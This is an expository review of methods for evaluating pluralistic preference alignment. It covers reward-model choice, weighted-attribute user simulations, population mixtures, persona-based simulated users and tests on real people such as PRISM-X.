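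*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, another Llama-based model of the same size. Both chose correctly on about 94% of diagnostic pairs, but ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident wording and heavy formatting, while Skywork-Reward gave lower scores to both. The wording and formatting results each rest on only two pairs of responses, so they justify a larger test but don't establish that the models differ in these ways.

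Reward models that differ in accuracy on a standard benchmark can also perform about equally well on questions of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On a benchmark of subjective preferences, they scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored almost the same. Choosing the most accurate reward model on a standard benchmark may therefore help little when the test concerns differences in people's preferences.

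### Scores change, but rankings may not

Replacing the reward model almost always changes the absolute scores. In Nadaf's comparison, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 4 to 10 points for Skywork-Reward, depending on the category, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to unscaled scores, gives the higher-scoring response a 99.8% chance of winning when the gap is 6.4 points and a 52% chance when it is 0.08. A reward of 0.7 from one model therefore can't be compared with a reward of 0.7 from another.

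For someone choosing a training method, it matters more whether the ranking of methods changes. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the true average quality of two methods' responses at the held-out weighting, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the scoring model's average errors on those responses. The measured lead of method A is

$$(Q_A - Q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If the scoring model overrates both methods equally, one method's measured lead over the other is still accurate. The ranking can be wrong only if the errors favor one method, for example because its answers are longer and the scoring model overrates length.

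Such a difference is more likely when the same reward model supplies the labels and the final scores, because a method can score higher by learning that model's mistakes. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses separate models for the two roles. A "picker" reward model, trained on a tenth of the data, selects responses, and an "oracle", trained on all the data, scores them. In one comparison, a competing method uses the oracle for both steps, which the paper describes as deliberately unfair to its own method.

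In the ArmoRM test, every method learns from ArmoRM's labels, but some may learn more of its errors than others. If ordinary DPO fits the labels most closely, errors included, ArmoRM overrates it, and an independent judge would show an even larger lead for the robust methods. If the robust methods instead lead because their models write in a style that ArmoRM overrates, an independent judge would show a smaller lead or none. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

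No one seems to have published scores for the emotion or ArmoRM policies from a different reward model, a language-model judge or people. The closest evidence comes from related experiments, where Gupta and colleagues' conditioned policy still beat the alternatives when Gemini judged the responses. The chi-squared version of REBEL also did best when tested against crowdworkers' choices, but that test measured only preference accuracy and involved no training on a mixture. These results suggest that a ranking can stay the same when the judge changes, but they don't show that this holds at held-out weightings.

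### A check with several reward models

A tester could settle this by varying the reward model that labels the training data independently of the one that scores the trained policies. The tester would choose two or more reward models that score the same attributes, label the same response pairs with each one under the same training weighting, and train every method separately on each set of labels. The tester would then score every policy with every reward model at the held-out weighting. To make the scores comparable, the tester would express them as standard deviations above the reference model's average under the same reward model.

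The next table shows invented results for two training methods and two reward models, X and Y.

| Labels from | Scores from | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Y | Y | 0.85 | 0.65 | A |
| X | Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| Y | X | 0.35 | 0.45 | B |

A tester who used the same reward model for labels and scores would choose method A, whichever model it was. When the labels and scores come from different models, B scores higher both times. Both methods score lower in the last two rows, A by about 0.55 on average and B by only 0.20. In this example, much of A's advantage came from learning features specific to the model that labelled its data.

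If B won whenever Y was the scorer, regardless of the labels, X and Y would probably define the attribute differently. The tester would have to decide which definition was closer to the intended one, and more training runs wouldn't help with that. If A won in all four rows, the result would be much more convincing, though X and Y could still share an error.

The reward models should have different base models and training data so that they are less likely to share errors. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so a second Llama-based model would be a weak check. Few public reward models score several attributes separately, but a language model can serve as a second judge. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives a judge two responses and asks a separate question for each attribute, such as which response is more harmless or more correct. The judge chooses between the responses instead of scoring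 them, so the tester has to report a win rate for each attribute or ask the judge to compare the responses under a stated weighting.

The full check repeats every training run for each labelling model, with several runs per combination to separate real differences from chance. A partial check needs no new training. Anyone who has the existing policies can use them to generate new responses, score those with a second reward model, and ask people to compare a sample. If the ranking of the policies changed, the original result would depend on ArmoRM. If it didn't, the result could still depend on the training labels, because ArmoRM supplied them for every policy.

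## Whether new weights resemble a new population of people

If several reward models agreed, a tester would know that a result doesn't depend on one scorer, but not that it applies to people. It applies to people only if a new population differs from the old one in roughly the way that one weighting of the objectives differs from another, which all these tests assume.

Representing each user as a set of weights on shared attribute scores assumes that people care about the same attributes, judge each attribute the same way, combine them by a weighted sum, keep the same weights across prompts, and use the same prompts. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Someone may care about humor when the tester never scored it. Two people may both want harmless answers but disagree about whether a frank answer on abortion does harm.

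Non-negative weights further limit which users can be represented, because such weights can't express a dislike. *PRISM-X* cites research that found that Reddit users prefer informal responses, while people in the PRISM dataset dislike them.

The weighted sum can fail even for someone who follows a simple, fixed rule. Suppose a user rejects any response that scores below 0.5 on harmlessness and picks the most helpful of the rest. In the earlier example, this user prefers C (0.2 on helpfulness, 0.9 on harmlessness) to A (0.9 and 0.2), which implies a helpfulness weight below 0.5. On another prompt, one response scores 0.6 on both attributes, and the other scores 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.95 on harmlessness. The user picks the first, which implies a helpfulness weight above 0.875. No single weighting fits both choices, and a tester who fitted a separate weighting to each prompt would wrongly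 conclude that the user's priorities had changed.

### A mixed population is not an average person

Even if all five assumptions hold, the test usually uses one weighting, while a population has many. Suppose half of the users care only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness. Their average weighting is (0.5, 0.5), but they don't vote like a person with that weighting.

| Pair | Helpfulness half | Harmlessness half | Combined vote | Person with equal weights |
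|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | 50–50 | B |
| B or C | B | C | 50–50 | B |
| A or C | A | C | 50–50 | No preference |

A single reward model trained on the combined votes would score all three responses equally. The person with equal weights likes B best, but nobody in the mixed population does.

For a fixed policy, the average over the population is still easy to calculate. If user $u$ has weighting $w_u$, averaging the mixture reward over users gives the mixture reward at their average weighting $\bar{w}$:

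$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_{w_u}(x,y)\big] = r_{\bar{w}}(x,y)$$

A result at a held-out weighting is therefore the average result for any population with that average weighting, provided that a score of 0.6 means as much to one user as to another. This counts in the test's favor, but the average doesn't show how the benefit is spread among users. A policy that always gives A earns 0.9 from one half of the users and 0.2 from the other, while a policy that always gives B earns 0.6 and 0.7. A system with data on which half each user belonged to could give A to the first half and C to the second, and earn 0.9 from everyone.

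The difference between a crowd and an average person can also nearly vanish if the simulated raters choose noisily enough. With the scores above and Bradley–Terry choices, the mixed population picks A over B 47.6% of the time, and the person with equal weights does so 47.5%. If all the scores were ten times as large, raters would choose more consistently and the figures would be 48% and 27%, so the average person would be a poor substitute for the crowd. If Xu and colleagues left their scores unscaled when they drew the emotion labels, those labels are almost the same as a crowd's would be if one rater in ten cared only about anger and the rest cared only about fear.

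### Recovering the groups from their choices

A tester who suspects that a dataset mixes several groups of raters might try to separate them, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MoPLEx* why comparing responses in pairs may not be enough. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank four responses P, Q, R, S, and the other half rank them Q, P, S, R. In a second population, half rank them P, Q, S, R and half rank them Q, P, R, S. In both populations, the votes between P and Q and between R and S are even, and everyone prefers P and Q to R and S. Rankings of any three responses are also the same in both. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer P to Q also prefer R to S.

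A weighting should explain that link between choices. If P beats Q and R beats S on helpfulness, users who put a high weight on helpfulness should choose P over Q and R over S.

Li and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It picks the top response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks each next response the same way from those that remain. Adapting an earlier theorem, they show that for $k$ groups, two different sets of groups can fit rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses equally well. Two groups may therefore need rankings of four responses, and four groups may need rankings of eight.

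In one experiment, each artificial response had a list of whole numbers, and each group ranked responses by one of those numbers, which put the groups at the corners of the simplex. When there were three or four groups, a small language model trained on pairs assigned rankings to groups no better than chance. With longer rankings, the model recovered the groups.

Real datasets rarely have such long rankings, so MoPLEx lengthens them by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them below the ones that raters ranked. On UltraFeedback, where each of the four rating criteria served as a group, it assigned 71% of rankings to the right group, compared with about 27% for three methods that use pairs. On simulated people with 12 demographic profiles, it assigned 57% correctly, compared with 18% to 20% for the other methods.

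The program assumes that every group ranks the added responses last, so they contain no new judgments. They explain only part of the improvement. On UltraFeedback, MoPLEx predicted 75.0% of pairwise preferences within the groups with the generated responses and 70.7% without them. A version that broke the rankings into pairs reached 71.6%. Earlier methods reached 58% to 61%.

The theorem also assumes less information than many testers have. It allows each group to give each response any score, and it treats every ranking as coming from an unknown person. If the dataset records who made each choice, the tester can check whether the person who preferred P to Q also preferred R to S. Attribute scores also help, because a population split evenly between two corners ties on every pair where the attributes conflict, however large the difference in scores, while a consistent person with equal weights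 always picks the response with the higher total.

### Weights fitted to real people

PRISM records who made each choice, so researchers have fitted attribute weights to individual participants. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) start with 41 attributes, such as emotional, concise and technical. To score a response on one of them, they tell a small language model to be, for example, an emotional assistant, and measure how much this raises the response's probability. A person's weight for an attribute is proportional to the total amount by which their preferred responses outscore the rejected ones on that attribute. They fitted these weights to six PRISM participants who had each judged more than 50 pairs.

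The calculation is fast, but it handles each attribute separately. If a person's preferred responses are both concise and direct, both attributes get full credit for the same choices, whereas a regression would divide the credit between them. Poor predictions from these weights therefore don't prove that a weighted sum is the wrong model.

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) lets a person's weights vary from prompt to prompt. For each prompt in a person's history, it picks the three attributes, out of 42, that best explain the person's choice. For a new prompt, it reuses the attributes from the most similar earlier prompt. On PRISM, this method predicted about 66% of choices, while Drift's fixed weights predicted 56% to 61%, depending on the language model. EXACT also did worse when it used one set of attributes for all of a person's prompts.

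If preferences do change with the prompt, then one person's choices can also look like those of a mixed population. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 for programming questions and 0.1 for medical ones has an average weight of 0.5. A model fitted to that average would choose B for both kinds of question, although this person prefers A for one and C for the other.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. Yu and colleagues sampled ten people per run, with about 20 pairs each, and tested on a fifth of the pairs. With around 40 test pairs, chance alone should shift a run's accuracy by about seven points, but they report standard deviations of one point or less across their three runs. They also split the data by pair, and PRISM has several pairs per prompt, so a test prompt may also be among the earlier prompts. This overlap helps a method that looks up similar earlier prompts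 but does little for one with fixed weights.

Their examples of changing preferences are single choices. One annotator preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne and flowing prose for last-minute study tips. That annotator may have a stable preference for each topic, or might choose differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers searched for large differences, so the list shows that such differences occur but not how often.

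These two methods were tested on the same people whose choices they had used. In the harder tests on new PRISM participants, described earlier, personal weights improved accuracy by a percentage point or less over a single model for everyone. Cai and colleagues' method correctly predicted 65% of new participants' choices overall, but only 38% for the tenth of participants it predicted worst. The researchers describe these participants as having unusual or inconsistent preferences.

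Much of that variation could be luck. Kim and colleagues count an average of 19.5 pairs per PRISM participant, so a test on half of each participant's pairs has about ten. If every participant were equally predictable, at 65%, and had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. The worst fifth would average 44% and the worst half 53%, the same figures Cai and colleagues report. The results therefore give little evidence of a group whom the shared features fail to describe. They don't rule one out either, because ten pairs are too few to show whether a participant's low score reflects unusual preferences or chance.

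### New countries and later years

Testing on a new country would match the claim more closely than testing on a new person from the same pool. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on PRISM data. It tests them on people left out of training, but 85% of the participants in each country are in the training set, so no country is new. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), would also allow a test on new countries. For this dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India labelled responses according to their own opinions. No one seems to have fitted attribute weights in some of these countries and tested them in another.

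Such a test would have to account for differences in prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own, so a difference between two people's choices may come from their weights or from what they asked. Shenfeld and colleagues say they could not use PRISM directly because their method needs several people to judge the same prompts. They split their data so that they could estimate a new user's weights from familiar prompts and run the final test on new ones.

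Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, start from a survey instead of ratings of chatbot responses. The Integrated Values Survey has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response, for about 500,000 examples in total. For instance, the answers of someone who valued obedience in children might become a parenting question with two pieces of advice.

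Agarwal and colleagues kept only survey questions about what people ought to do, such as how to rank family against leisure. Two different answers to such a question can be equally helpful, honest and coherent. If they are, no weighting of those attributes would distinguish a respondent in Japan from one in Zimbabwe, and a tester would need attributes that measure the values themselves.

Converting survey answers into synthetic preferences preserved country differences fairly well. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic preferences, where chance was 20%. Models trained on one country's examples also moved closer to that country's scores on a separate cultural survey, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of the comparison methods. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared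 responses and judged those of the PLURAL-trained models more typical of their country's values. But the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most, and asked evaluators what was typical of their country, not what they wanted themselves. Each model had also trained on its target country, so the results show that a model can learn differences between countries, but not that training on some countries prepares it for another.

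There is better evidence about change over time. *PRISM-X* surveyed 530 PRISM participants again about two years after they had first rated responses. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Even so, 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how they wanted AI to behave still fitted. Just under half edited it, mostly lightly. Showing people their old statement probably encourages them to agree with it, but there was no sign of the large reversal that a move from 0.1 to 0.9 in a weight represents.

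The same participants compared four models without knowing which was which. One had trained on everyone's PRISM choices together. Another had also learned a set of weights for each participant. These weights combine shared vectors placed before the prompt, not attribute scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points and the personalized model 5.8 points above the original. Most of the gain therefore came from training on varied people's choices, and only about 1.5 points came from learning individual weights.

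The researchers suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through their prompts. If people who ask about religion tend to want one style and people who ask for career advice want another, the model can serve both without knowing anything else about them. A test that changes the weights but keeps the prompts fixed removes this link between prompts and preferences, so it may make a fixed policy look worse than it would be with real users. The same adaptation would make the policy worse when new users ask familiar questions but want different answers.

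### Role-played users

In persona prompting, a language model plays a given person, whereas a weighted user's choices are computed from a weighted sum of reward models. The failures of persona prompting are therefore evidence about weighted users only by analogy. With either technique, however, a simulated population can match a real one on average without any simulated person matching a real one. This risk also limits what can be concluded from PersonalLLM's survey scores.

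*PRISM-X* measured both kinds of match. GPT-4o played each returning participant, using their demographic details and self-described values. It ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other. The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

| | Correlation of overall model scores | Favorite model predicted | Average rank agreement |
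|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own | 0.98 | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Participants' own consistency | – | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Guessing | – | 25% | 0 |

The researchers measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau. They measured each participant's consistency by comparing the ranking that person gave with the ranking implied by their ratings in the same trial. The better simulation's agreement was only about a third of the way from guessing to the participants' own consistency.

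The correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 are less impressive than they look because each is based on only four data points, one per model. The simulation that used real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the result that matters most for personalization research.

The researchers also estimated something close to attribute weights by scoring responses on several traits and estimating how each affected people's ratings, with length held constant. One extra point of specificity, on a scale from 1 to 10, added 4.9 points to a rating. An extra point of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, added 2.3 points, and one of seeking a personal relationship added 1.1. In a similar analysis of first choices, specificity and sycophancy affected simulated users' choices about as much as people's, though relationship-seeking had less effect on GPT-4o's choices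 when it held its own conversations. The simulated users' weights were therefore nearly correct for the population, even though their predictions for individuals were poor.

Simulated users also raised different topics. Real participants asked about abortion, immigration to the UK and recent news, while GPT-4o tended towards general policy debates such as universal basic income. Its choices also depended heavily on presentation order. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%, whereas people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers used a simple prompt, so newer simulations may be better.

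Conjoint experiments, a method used in political science, more closely resemble a test of attribute weights. People choose between profiles, such as two candidates or two immigrants, whose attributes vary at random. Researchers estimate how much each attribute raises the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over the other attributes. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six such studies, covering 13 set-ups, with respondents simulated by five language models. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same profiles.

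In every set-up, all five models passed the tests on how often each attribute level appeared in the chosen profiles. None passed the test of whether simulated respondents made the same choices as their human counterparts. On the intermediate tests, the models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right but its size wrong. The models also differed from one another by more than sampling error explains.

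The tests that every model passed are easy. One allows a Hellinger distance (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of up to 0.3. If people chose men and women equally often and the simulation chose men 80% of the time, the distance would be about 0.23. The other requires a high correlation between people's and models' shares across all attribute levels. Shares are near 50% for an attribute with two levels and near 10% for one with ten, so even random choices can produce a high correlation when attributes have different numbers of levels. Hung and colleagues found the average effects harder to match, but matching them would still not show that a model had reproduced the mixture of people behind them, because opposing preferences cancel out in an average.

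Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, put human judges back into three steps of personalization: extracting facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing the response. The facts describe users rather than responses, for example "is a Java developer". The second step bears on whether weights stay the same across prompts. Human judges considered only about 20% of a user's facts relevant to a given prompt, even after the researchers removed user-prompt pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant facts. Language models marked 40% to 60% as relevant.

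The models also agreed with one another more than people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between models and people. Agreement among several simulators is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as is agreement among reward models that share errors.

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators judge personalized responses on behalf of other users. The annotators rated 54.6% of the responses no better than a generic one, while language models gave the same responses higher scores. The users themselves might have liked the personalized responses more, or found them more intrusive.

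### Artificial and natural shifts

Image classification researchers have faced the same question. They often test models on photographs altered with noise, blur or simulated fog, hoping that a model that handles these changes will also handle new real-world photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, such as photographs collected later or in different settings. Training on larger and more varied data helped most. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that some training on artificially altered images did improve accuracy on paintings and other renditions of objects, though no method helped with every natural change.

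Taori and colleagues measured a model's robustness by how much its accuracy under a shift exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict, so that a model that was better at everything would not seem robust for that reason alone. Comparing TPO's lead before and after a change of weights serves the same purpose.

The comparison with images is limited. A model can label a foggy picture of a dog correctly by ignoring the fog, because the fog doesn't change the right label. A new weighting changes which response is right, so a policy has to adapt to it to succeed. The image results are a reason to check whether success with new weights carries over to people, but they don't show that it fails to.

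Preference prediction offers a small check of this kind, because researchers have tried the same methods on simulated users and on real people. The next table gives each method's lead over a single model for everyone, in percentage points of accuracy on new users. The simulated results come from Bose and colleagues, at the setting where users differ most, and the PRISM results come from Cai and colleagues. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users.

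| Method | Lead on PersonalLLM's simulated users | Lead on PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| PAL | +0.1 | −2.8 |
| *LoRe* | +6.9 | −1.1 |

Two of the methods gained nothing on either simulated users or people, and the third gained a lot on simulated users but failed on people. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Simulated users who follow a weighted sum are easier to predict than people, whose choices are noisier and may break any of the five assumptions. A method that can't predict simulated users is therefore unlikely to predict people, unless it relies on something only people have, such as preferences that depend on the prompt.

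That is one good reason to keep artificial tests. Another is that changing the weights on a fixed set of responses changes only one thing, by an amount the tester controls. When a model does worse in a new country, the prompts, topics, and raters' standards and priorities have usually all changed together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them caused it. Changing the weights also takes far less time than an experiment like *PRISM-X*, which took each participant about 52 minutes.

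An experiment could check whether a test with new weights predicts the results of a test with new people. People from two countries would judge the same pairs of responses, and the tester would count how often the majorities disagreed. The tester would then choose a change of weights that flipped the same share of labels, and use several methods to train models on the first country's choices and on the artificial labels. If the methods that did best on the new weights also did best on the second country, the cheaper test with new weights could replace the test with new people, at least for populations that differ about as much as these two.
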